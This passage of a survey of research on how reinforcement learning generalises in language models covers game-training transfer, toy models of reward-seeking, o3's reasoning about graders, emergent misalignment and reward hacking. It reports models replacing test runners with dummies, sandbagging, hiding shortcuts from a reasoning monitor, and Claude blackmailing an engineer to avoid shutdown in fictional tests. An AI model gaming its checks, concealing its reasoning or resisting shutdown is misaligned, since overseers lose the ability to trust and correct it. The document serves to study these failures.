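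After training on both games, the model's average on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. A model that other researchers had trained by reward on mathematics, from the same starting point, scored 50.1%. The gains were much larger in geometry and in arithmetic about pictures of simple three-dimensional scenes. The researchers tested several explanations with Snake alone:

| Snake training | Mathematics | Geometry | Scene arithmetic |
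|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
| Reward for correct moves | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |
| The same, without reasoning hints | 48.0 | 50.1 | 80.4 |
| Reward for matching random moves | 47.5 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| Imitation | 38.0 | 32.1 | 71.5 |

Random rewards had produced large gains on other Qwen models but did little here, so the model must have learned something from the correct moves. The hints in the prompts are a bigger problem for the claim about mathematics. Another model wrote them, and they included advice such as finding the nearest apple by calculating distances on the grid. Without the hints, training on Snake added only 0.3 points in mathematics, though the gain in scene arithmetic hardly changed.

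In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on three text games: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation, and Kuhn poker, which has two players and only three cards. The model played both sides, so its opponent improved as it did, as in hide-and-seek. It earned 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Because one side may have an advantage, the researchers subtracted each side's average result from its reward. Without this correction, the model eventually stopped writing out any reasoning.

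Training Qwen3-4B-Base through self-play on games raised its average score on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training included no mathematics questions. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4%, while imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it to only 39.7%. Training against random opponents failed, and training against a fixed opponent helped less than self-play because the model learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses.

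The gains depended strongly on the starting model. Three base models gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 and a model already trained to imitate DeepSeek R1 gained 1.4. This supports the earlier explanation of why Hu and colleagues found so little transfer.

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) had less success when they tried to reproduce the result in *Stratagem*. They ran the official code on Qwen3-4B-Base and measured 45% on the AMC-23 mathematics competition, down from 50% before training, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. AMC-23 has only 40 problems, so the drop is just two problems. But the rerun also scored about 71% on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, against the original 78.2%. The size of the original gain is therefore uncertain.

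Feng and colleagues argue that rewarding wins also reinforces rules of thumb that are useless elsewhere, such as "King beats Queen". In their method, GPT-4 rates how abstract the reasoning is, and training gives more weight to games with abstract reasoning. This raised the score on AMC-23 to 60%. However, the reward is no longer a simple win or loss, because it also depends on a strong model's assessment of which reasoning is worth learning.

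In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on more games would help. A language model wrote 26 new games, and the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate Qwen3-32B playing them. The 4B model's average on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5% to 62.5%, and self-play with reward then raised it to 64.9%. But with the same amount of training text, imitating the larger model on the three original games gave 60.6%, and imitating it on ordinary reasoning questions gave 60.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how a stronger model reasons, whatever the subject, while the extra games and self-play with reward each added only about two points.

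Training on games, mathematics or chat seems to bring this base model to a similar level. It scored 78.2% on MATH-500 after the games in *SPIRAL*, and between 79% and 80% after mathematics or chat training in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. The groups tested their models differently, so small differences mean little, but the similar scores make it unlikely that games are especially good for training reasoning. The base model seems to have had room for a general improvement that many kinds of training can provide.

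### What might carry over

One explanation is that different subjects use the same reasoning habits. A poker player deciding whether to fold or call can work out the loss from each, and someone solving an equation can try each possible value in turn. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for such habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, presumably because fewer mathematics problems call for them.

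These counts don't show that the habits caused the higher scores. If the habits did cause them, models without the habits should gain most, and very different tasks could teach the habits. Both predictions fit the results for games and chat. Some gains should also be more specific to the training task. Training on Snake helped most with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, while training on Rotation helped more with angles and lengths.

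Such habits can extend beyond reasoning in the narrow sense. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming tasks raised Kimi K2.7 Code's scores on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20.0 points. The paper attributes the gains to the model learning "a way of finishing work", on the grounds that it already had most of the relevant knowledge.

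Another explanation is that training with reward changes a model less than imitation does. Reward selects among responses the model already produces, while imitation can push it towards text it would rarely write. Huan and colleagues measured how far each method moved the model's token probabilities on instruction-following prompts. The divergence from the base model was 0.019 after training with reward and 0.283 after imitation of solutions without long reasoning.

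This could explain why training with reward preserves other abilities, but not why it improves them. The size of the change also predicts the damage poorly. On tasks that need little reasoning, another measure, of change in the network's internal representations, was similar for the model trained with reward (36.9) and the model trained by imitation with long reasoning (38.2), but their average scores on such tasks were 53.2% and 21.1%.

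What a model imitates seems to matter more. In *ROSS* (2026), a model that had trained on mathematics imitated its own correct attempts and then did better at programming and following instructions. Imitating a stronger model also helped in *GameSmith*, so imitation does not necessarily damage a model.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on one-sided examples can make a model worse at recognising true theorems. The researchers made false statements by removing a condition from true theorems. For example, every prime number greater than 2 is odd, but without "greater than 2" the statement is false, because 2 is a counterexample. They trained Qwen3-4B to imitate such counterexamples, using only false statements. When the prompt asked for a counterexample, the share of true theorems the model recognised fell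 from 27% to zero.

Reward training on false statements repaired this, but how much depended on the reward. A simple reward for breaking the theorem's conclusion raised recognition to 65%. Recognition reached only 34% with a reward that gave partial credit for examples that met the remaining conditions and penalised the model for giving up. Both models were equally good at finding counterexamples, so the difference in recognition was not visible from their success in training.

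Zouak and colleagues also report transfer to ordinary mathematics. But before reward training, only 45% of the model's answers on their counterexample test were in the right format, compared with at least 97% afterwards. So some of the gain in ordinary mathematics may come from a change in how the model presents its answers.

The remaining explanation is that transfer depends on what the base model learned from text. If pretraining connected two subjects, training that helps with one can help with the other. Subjects that depend on facts the model hasn't learned should then gain little, which fits the weak results in medicine and law. The best test is to control the pretraining text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue did this and found that skill at word problems carried over only to settings the text had covered enough.

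This explanation is compatible with reasoning habits being shared across subjects. Reward can strengthen case-by-case analysis only if the base model sometimes uses it, and the habit can help in medicine only if the model also knows enough about the possible diagnoses.

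## Whether varied training favours seeking reward

A model can learn to use case-by-case analysis across subjects because it earns reward in many of them. It could learn to think about the grader in the same way, since working out what the tests will check can be useful in programming, mathematics and office work. Varied training is supposed to produce general ability, but it might therefore also produce a general motive to seek reward.

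Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will be scored well and acting on that, whatever the task. Training need not produce it, because a model could in principle get the highest score by memorising a good action for every training situation. But Turner acknowledged that a broad mix of tasks might encourage it. Researchers have since tried to determine when this would happen, and have looked for reward-seeking in one of OpenAI's models.

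### The Apollo toy model

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, proposed a "behavioral selection model" of how training shapes motives. In this model, a pattern of thought spreads if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces, and patterns that are common at the start have an advantage. A "motive" can be as small as a tendency to close every bracket in a program, and need not be a long-term goal.

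*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, turns this idea into equations. It sorts rollouts into those in which the model reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't. Let $p$ be the share of reward-seeking rollouts in an environment, $u$ their average reward, and $v$ the average reward of the rest. The model's expected reward is then

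$$R = p\,u + (1-p)\,v$$

The essay calls $u$ the reward-seeking skill and $v$ the local skill, meaning whatever the model has learned about scoring well in that one environment. All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, so the essay represents each by a number that can take any value. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, these are $p = \sigma(z)$, $u = \sigma(x)$ and $v = \sigma(y)$. If training moves $x$, $y$ and $z$ in the direction that raises $R$, they change at these rates:

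$$\dot z = \alpha_z\, p(1-p)(u-v), \qquad \dot x = \alpha_x\, p\,u(1-u), \qquad \dot y = \alpha_y\,(1-p)\,v(1-v)$$

The constants $\alpha$, called "learnabilities", set how easily training changes each quantity. Reward-seeking becomes more common when it scores better than local skill, but it grows very slowly while rare because few rollouts contain it. Each skill improves only through the rollouts that use it, and improves more slowly as it nears perfection.

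Suppose a model reasons about reward in 0.1% of its rollouts and succeeds in 60% of those. In the other 99.9% it succeeds 40% of the time. If all the learnabilities are 1, the initial push towards reward-seeking is 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.2, or about 0.0002. The initial push on local skill is 0.999 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.24, which is 1,200 times as strong. In a single environment, local skill therefore rises past 60% while reward-seeking is still at about 0.1%. After that, rollouts that reason about reward succeed less often than the others, so training makes them rarer.

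If the model trains on many such environments at once, learning to think about the grader in one will also make it think about the grader somewhat more often in the others. In the extreme case, this habit carries over completely and local skills don't carry over at all. The push towards reward-seeking is then multiplied by the number of environments, and 1,200 environments are enough to cancel the lead of local skill.

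Cancelling the initial lead does not settle which side wins, because the skills keep changing. The outcome also depends on whether the model's skill at reward-seeking carries over along with the habit. Solving the equations for this example gives the following results:

| Environments | What carries over between them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Reward-seeking stays near 0.1%, then declines. |
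| 1,200 | The habit of thinking about reward | Reward-seeking peaks below 0.2%, then declines. |
| 3,500 | The habit of thinking about reward | Reward-seeking takes over. |
| 1,200 | The habit and the skill at using it | Reward-seeking takes over. |

An "environment" in this calculation is a kind of task with its own local skill. A set of 40,000 arithmetic questions would probably count as one environment.

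The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments training needs to favour it. *Physics of RL* finds that the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. In the example with complete transfer, reward-seeking that starts ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments. The essay also simulates up to 10,000 environments of varying difficulty, with more transfer between similar ones, and finds the same kind of line. This result requires reward-seeking to help on average and to transfer at least as well as local skills. The essay adjusts the simulations to make their scales comparable, so the slopes of the lines are meaningful but the absolute numbers of environments are not.

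### The assumptions behind the result

The result depends heavily on $u$ being larger than $v$ at the start, or on reward-seeking being quick to learn. *Physics of RL* defends this assumption by arguing that thinking about reward always helps in training, provided the model is intelligent enough, can work out what the grader rewards, and isn't penalised for long reasoning. A very capable model facing a simple grader meets these conditions. A weaker model that spends its effort guessing at hidden tests may write worse code than one that just fixes the bug.

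The toy model also assumes that transfer from different environments adds up, so a thousand small effects equal one effect a thousand times larger. It treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, although guessing what a unit test checks and guessing what a human reader likes may be different habits. It also keeps programming skill separate from reward-seeking, so getting better at programming does not improve rollouts in which the model programs while thinking about the grader. The essay calls this last assumption probably unrealistic and notes that reward-seeking would spread more easily if those rollouts could draw on local skill.

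A reader's more basic objection, in the comments on the essay, was that arithmetic also carries over between environments but is not reward-seeking. The toy model has only two kinds of rollout, so everything other than reward-seeking counts as a local skill. A real model can learn arithmetic, careful reading and the habit of checking its work, which are all useful in many environments, so variety favours them too. If these skills spread first, $v$ will be high everywhere and reward-seeking will add less.

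Given this objection, we can't conclude that variety favours reward-seeking just because it favours habits that carry over between environments. The weaker claim, that variety gives reward-seeking a better chance than it would have in a single environment, still holds, because reward-seeking no longer has to compete with separate tricks for each environment, though it still has to compete with other general habits.

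The same reader wanted the model to include how hard each behaviour is to learn. If learning the single habit of seeking reward gives good results in every environment, training should favour it, however rare it is at first. But an AI that thinks about the grader still has to write the program. If seeking reward depends on skills specific to each environment, it may be easier for training to improve those skills without adding thoughts about grading.

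Redwood Research itself objects, in *Fitness-Seekers*, that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motives that training favours equally. For example, a model that cared only about being deployed would also try to score well if good scores led to deployment. These motives can produce the same training scores but could lead to very different behaviour later. The essay adds that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

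A reward-seeker is also not necessarily dangerous. Another commenter imagined an AI rewarded according to its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. It might seize control of its own reward signal, force the user to exercise on pain of death, or suggest sensible exercise routines. The reply from the essay's side was that an AI suggesting sensible routines could also be a reward-seeker, if it reasoned about what a good grader would want. A system can therefore seek reward and still behave acceptably, although one that depends on guessing what a grader wants is hard to predict where there is no grader.

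### The habits a model starts with

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, looks more closely at how much the starting mix of strategies matters. It studies a single task with a few competing strategies. In its equations, the push on each strategy equals its current share multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average.

Suppose honest attempts at a task succeed 80% of the time and cheating always works. A model that begins with 30% honest attempts, 1% cheating and 69% failures has an average reward of 0.25. The push on each behaviour is its frequency times the difference between its reward and the average, which gives 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165 for honest work and 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075 for cheating. Honest work therefore grows first, although cheating earns more. But once 99% of attempts are honest and 1% are cheating, the average reward is 0.802.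 Honest work is now slightly below average and cheating is well above it, so the good starting point only delays cheating, which gradually replaces honest work as training continues.

The result is different if two motives earn the same reward. Whichever is more common at first gets larger updates and comes to dominate, and the scores look the same either way. The same training could therefore produce a model that solves coding tasks to help the user or one that solves them for a high score, depending on slight differences in the starting point. Geodesic warns that its equations don't prove that large language models behave this way, and the equations don't account for how varied the training is.

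If the starting share matters so much, developers could try to lower it by removing information about graders from a model's training text. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, supports removing descriptions of specific training environments but is wary of removing general knowledge about grading. Present models seem to follow automatic graders to the letter but pay more attention to what human readers want. A model that knew less about automatic graders might stop distinguishing the two situations and could take people's requests just as literally. Puria offers this only as one possible scenario, to argue that researchers know too little about models' motives to predict the effect of removing such knowledge.

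The toy model gives a further reason not to rely on this remedy alone. If transfer is complete, training on ten times as many environments would undo the effect of making reward-seeking ten times rarer in the base model.

### Trait Selection Decomposition

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework. Teun van der Weij and six colleagues call it Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait is anything that can be more or less common in a model's rollouts, such as reward-seeking. The framework breaks down changes in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause them, and quantifies each one. It has much the same purpose as the Price equation, which Soubki and colleagues applied to traits that nobody meant to reward.

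Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on several training set-ups and models. Knowing the size of each pressure should help developers choose a remedy, because a trait that spreads by earning reward directly needs a different remedy from one that spreads another way. For example, if cheating earns reward, a developer can fix the grader.

The framework predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking, even when total compute is fixed. This improves on the toy model, in which each added environment also adds training. The prediction could hold because spreading the same amount of training over more environments gives each local skill less practice, making it much less able to compete with a habit that is useful everywhere. If a developer runs 1.2 million rollouts in one environment, all of them practise the same local skill.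 If the rollouts are spread evenly over 1,200 environments, each local skill is practised in only 1,000 of them, while the general habit is still practised in all 1.2 million.

The prediction applies to arithmetic and careful reading as much as to reward-seeking. It therefore supports both the hope that a large collection of environments will build general ability and the worry that it will build a general tendency to seek reward from the grader.

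### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

The best public record of such an interest developing comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined versions of the model saved during part of its reward training, before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model's behaviour when the scenario itself doesn't supply that information.

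The researchers evaluated the saved versions on hard engineering problems and on tests of whether a model behaves as its developers want when it has a reason not to. In one of these tests, the model answers a private survey that will decide its powers in a later deployment. It must then give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrade if the answers seem too power-seeking. The test measures whether the model changes its answers in the copy.

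During this stage of training, the share of behaviour tests in which the model wrote that someone might be testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training included no tasks of this kind, so the habit must have carried over from other tasks. The model never mentioned alignment tests on the engineering problems, but metagaming in the broader sense increased both there and in games.

Some of the reasoning was explicit, such as one rollout in the survey task that included the words "we only care about grade for this conversation". The model considered a growing range of ideas about what might earn reward, and sometimes searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there. It also used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" more often for whatever might be judging it. These terms were hard to find without reading many rollouts by hand, so simple word counts could miss much of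 this reasoning.

Models wrote longer reasoning as training went on, but this does not fully explain the increase in metagaming. In a task about falsifying records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The model seems to have become more inclined to think about evaluation, but it did not become significantly better at telling tests from real use when the researchers asked it directly.

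The incentives in a task made a large difference to how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. In one version of a question-answering test, the researchers told the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above a certain threshold, and its reasoning about the evaluation increased during training. In another version, the model would not be deployed if it scored below the threshold, and this reasoning did not increase. Apparently the model reasoned more about the evaluation only when doing well would have an unwelcome result.

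None of this establishes that reward was the model's goal. A reward-seeker would need to reason about oversight, but a system with honest aims might also find it useful. In the survey task, such reasoning became more common, while the rate of misbehaviour fluctuated without a significant overall change. Successful cheating on the training tasks stayed very rare, and the researchers found no sign of a generally malicious character.

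Later training did not reliably remove it. The results below compare the end of the reward training stage with the finished model, which had also trained for safety:

| Test | Metagaming | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a reason to underperform | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

In a third test, which gave the model an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether metagaming fell in the record-keeping test because the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or because it had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Penalising those thoughts is not a safe way to teach the model to behave well for good reasons, because it could just teach the model not to write them down.

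Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding agent inside the company, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These rates come from different models and can't be compared directly. They count only reasoning that a model wrote down and a monitor flagged.

### Setting the grader against the user

A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to help its user, as long as the grader rewards help. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the coin agent, whose goal became visible only when someone moved the coin. The paper's experiment does the equivalent for a language model by making it believe that the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

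The researchers write documents that state the beliefs, then train the model on them as ordinary text. For example, the documents might say that the grader favours short answers and that users prefer long ones. The researchers then give the model tasks and count how often it does what each party prefers. If it mostly writes short answers, it is following the grader's preference over the users'.

The researchers could have put the same information in the prompt, but a model that reads about its grader just before a task may infer that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Information learned from training documents is more like the rest of the model's background knowledge. This difference matters especially for o3, which already tended to reason about why it had been given a task.

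The accompanying paper, Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in one reward training run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. This is stronger evidence of a motive than the metagaming results, because it shows what the model did when the two parties wanted different things. Better memory for the documents is unlikely to explain the increase, since the model learned about both parties and could have used that knowledge to please either.

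The result comes from a single training run, and from a model that had not yet received the training meant to make it put users first. A participant in the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* asked whether the method works only because models have not yet learned to distrust their training documents. Models could learn this distrust if developers began using such tests to decide how to train them. The researchers also did little to explore whether the method can measure other tendencies, such as flattery.

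Other evidence suggests that a model's interest in the grader can be strong but limited to certain situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on badly designed tasks. The model cheated inventively on graded work, but outside such work it behaved no worse than the ordinary model unless the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

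Both o3 studies show that a model's interest in the grader can grow during training. They can't show that variety caused the growth, because neither compares a varied set of environments with a narrow one. *Physics of RL* outlines an experiment that could. Researchers would choose tasks on which thinking about reward helps, and train a small language model to think about reward often enough for reinforcement to strengthen the habit. They would then train copies on each environment separately to measure how far the habit and each skill carry over, and train further copies on larger and larger sets of environments. If the theory is right, reward-seeking should need a smaller starting share to become dominant as the sets grow.

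## How far habits learned from a narrow reward spread

Training can unintentionally strengthen habits other than reward-seeking. A model rewarded for passing tests might also become more agreeable, or more willing to cheat in other kinds of work. Researchers have found clear cases of habits that stay close to the tasks that produced them and of habits that spread. Developers can deal with a narrow habit where it appears, but when habits spread, a fault in one grader can change how a model behaves almost everywhere.

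### How an unrewarded trait becomes more common

The Price equation gives the exact change in any trait during one training update, and Soubki and colleagues derive it in a few lines. Let $P_t(x,a)$ be the probability of prompt $x$ with output $a$ before the update, and let $s(x,a)$ measure how strongly that output shows the trait. The update multiplies each probability by some factor $\omega(x,a)$, so the new average level of the trait is

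$$T_{t+1} = \sum P_{t+1}\,s = \sum P_t\,\omega\,s = \mathbb{E}[\omega s]$$

Probabilities add up to 1 before and after the update, so the average of $\omega$ must be 1. The old average, $\mathbb{E}[s]$, therefore equals $\mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s]$, and subtracting it gives

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

A trait becomes more common if training makes the outputs that show it more likely. Suppose 30% of a model's answers contain an apology, and an update makes those answers 1.2 times as likely on average. They now make up 36% of all answers. The rise of 0.06 is the covariance between whether an answer contains an apology and the factor by which the update changes its probability. Apologies may have become more common only because they often appeared in answers that were correct for other reasons.

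The full equation has a second term, $\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$, for cases where the score of the same output changes. This term is zero for traits in the text, such as whether an answer contains an apology, because the same text always gets the same score. It matters for traits measured inside the network, because an update can change how the network represents the same text.

Soubki and colleagues call a trait that spreads this way a hitchhiker, and compare it to the results of a Soviet breeding experiment. Starting in 1959, Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

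In one arithmetic experiment, models rewarded for correct answers also learned to follow suggested answers, but only when the suggestions in training were right at least half the time. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or training included none, the effect of suggestions stayed near zero. Each question had four options, so a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a random guess. The models could also write at most 16 tokens per answer, which left hardly any room for working and increased the incentive to copy.

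To separate this habit from ordinary mistakes, the researchers paired each of 512 test questions with two different wrong suggestions and checked whether the model's answer changed with the suggestion. The suggestions were worded differently from those in training, so the models had learned more than a response to particular phrases. However, the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions.

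The equation also worked for traits inside a network. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during training on school mathematics. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. The equation's estimates for single updates correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes.

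This accuracy is of limited use for prediction, because calculating $\omega$ requires the updated model, so the equation can explain a change only after it has happened. The equation also holds for any set of prompts, whether a habit stays in arithmetic or reaches every conversation, so only experiments can distinguish the two cases. For example, training on code changes the answers to medical questions because the same weights produce both, but the equation doesn't determine by how much.

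### Selfish play and insecure code

One such experiment began with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a language model for its own payoff over repeated rounds against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to betray its opponent, which the reward favoured.

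The researchers then gave the trained model three other tests: the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum with another who has no say; a measure of how someone weighs their own gains against other people's; and a questionnaire about narcissism. The model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than before training. The first two tests, like the training game, involve dividing benefits between people, so the habits did spread, but not very far.

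In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found a much wider spread when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model then suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, recommended theft as a way to make money and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". Harmless material can have a similar effect. In a later experiment, a model trained to give the nineteenth-century names of birds also began to express nineteenth-century views about women.

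GPT-4o learned to write insecure code by imitation, so this result does not by itself show how reward affects a model. But reinforcement learning with a grader that favours bad advice has also made a model misaligned on a broad range of questions. The size of the effect varies a great deal between models. Fine-tuning the open model Olmo-32B on insecure code raised its average rate of misaligned behaviour by only about 4 percentage points.

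### Cheating on programming tests

The case most relevant to ordinary reward training is a model that learns to pass tests without solving the problem. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied this in programming environments from the company's production training. In one version of the experiment, they first trained a model on invented documents describing ways to cheat. Once reward had taught the model to cheat, it also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work on AI safety, although it had not been rewarded for any of these behaviours.

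Others found less misalignment when they repeated the experiment with open models in early 2026. They used programming problems that a model could cheat on in three ways, such as making the program exit before the tests ran. In four runs, Olmo models learned about the tricks from documents and then learned to use them through reward. Their average misalignment rates ranged from 5.7 to 12.8%. Most of the misalignment came from a single test about framing a colleague, where the rates ranged from 15 to 65%. The rates were only 2.1 to 3.5% on open-ended questions like those that produced the praise of Hitler.

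Two of the four models tested became significantly more misaligned after training on the invented documents, before any training by reward. One of the Olmo models also became slightly more misaligned in a comparison run where cheating was impossible. Some of the effect attributed to rewarded cheating may therefore have come from other parts of the training.

Another replication, in 2026, did not use the documents. Researchers rewarded Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b in a wide range of programming environments with exploitable graders, and let the models discover the exploits themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. In one environment, it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The cheating carried over to unfamiliar tasks, including one where the model tried to make a calculation appear faster by doing it before the timer started.

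However, neither model became malicious. On the six tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, the scores stayed around zero, apart from one test that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed before training. Both models could become broadly misaligned, and did when the researchers fine-tuned them to imitate bad behaviour. The cheating also had limits. In a maze task, the model could have found and exploited the file that calculated its reward, but it often didn't look. It seems to have learned a collection of tricks and some inclination to use them, without a strong drive to find new ones.

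Habits learned from a narrow reward may spread widely less often than the best-known results suggest. Some researchers say that they and others tried and failed to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding cheating, and did not publish those results.

When Anthropic trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks, the model's misbehaviour spread widely, but mainly within graded work. Qi, Wright and colleagues note in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that the starting model never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, which makes reward for cheating a plausible cause of the trained model's attacks.

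A habit can also spread from trivial cases to serious ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tested this with invented tasks in which cheating harmed someone. After models learned by imitation to cheat where the harm was minor, their rate of successful cheating on tasks with serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Among models that had practised cheating only where nobody was checking, success at evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. The tasks had very similar structures, which probably helped the habit carry over.

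### Training for good behaviour

Good habits might spread as well as bad ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI by replacing 5% of a model's usual reward training with conversations designed to reward traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. In one conversation, a user preparing an article asks whether a medical trial the model cited earlier is real. Training rewards the model for withdrawing the claim and explaining what the evidence does support.

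The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and three showed significant declines. Deceptive use of software tools became less common, although none of the added training targeted tool use.

This training covered fifteen traits in twelve subjects, so it was not narrow. A more informative version rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health, and it improved results on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of cheating in programming and deception in written reasoning. Even this reward was far from a simple proxy goal. Each conversation had its own list of what a good response should do, so the grader supplied much more guidance than a check of the final answer would.

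Anthropic's experience shows that training on good behaviour can also stay narrow. In fictional tests, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a competing AI. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to correct this in Claude Sonnet 4. They began with about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, then changed what the examples contained:

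| Training examples | Approximate amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in a similar dilemma | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better explanations of its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

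Training on dilemmas similar to those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits covering a wider range of situations. Training on the advice examples did, and it matched the best result on the original tests with about a twenty-eighth as much text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a finished product, was trained on the artificial dilemmas and had a blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

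Most of these comparisons used imitation because it was faster, but Kutasov and colleagues say that reward training on the same prompts had similar effects. They also warn that their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

The results make low cheating rates on familiar tests hard to interpret. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, in a 25-scenario test by the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1%. Models from several other companies cheated more than 10% of the time. Developers can evidently keep cheating rare in a capable model, but a low rate could reflect either a general habit of honesty or practice on similar traps.

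### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Soubki and colleagues suggest discouraging an unwanted trait by subtracting a penalty for it from the reward, but the penalty may reduce only the visible signs of the trait. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that this happened at Google when a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

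An invented example shows how a penalty can do this. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts take a shortcut and mention it, 5% take one silently, and the other 75% are honest. Shortcuts always earn a reward of 1, while honest attempts succeed 60% of the time. The average reward is 0.70, so a silent shortcut scores 0.30 above average. Now subtract 1 from every attempt that mentions a shortcut:

| Kind of attempt | Advantage before the penalty | Advantage with the penalty |
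|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, mentioned | +0.30 | −0.50 |
| Shortcut, silent | +0.30 | +0.50 |
| Honest | −0.10 | +0.10 |

The penalty favours honest work, but it favours unreported shortcuts even more. In terms of the Price equation, not reporting shortcuts now covaries with reward. A better shortcut detector would help if it examined what the model did as well as what it wrote.

Models can also stop mentioning their cheating without a penalty of this kind. In the open-model experiments with three tricks, some runs included a separate term that discouraged the model from moving far from its original behaviour. When this term was strong, an Olmo model often reasoned honestly through the problem and then submitted a cheat anyway. The researchers compared only a few runs, so they did not claim that the term caused this behaviour.

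### What a model takes its behaviour to imply

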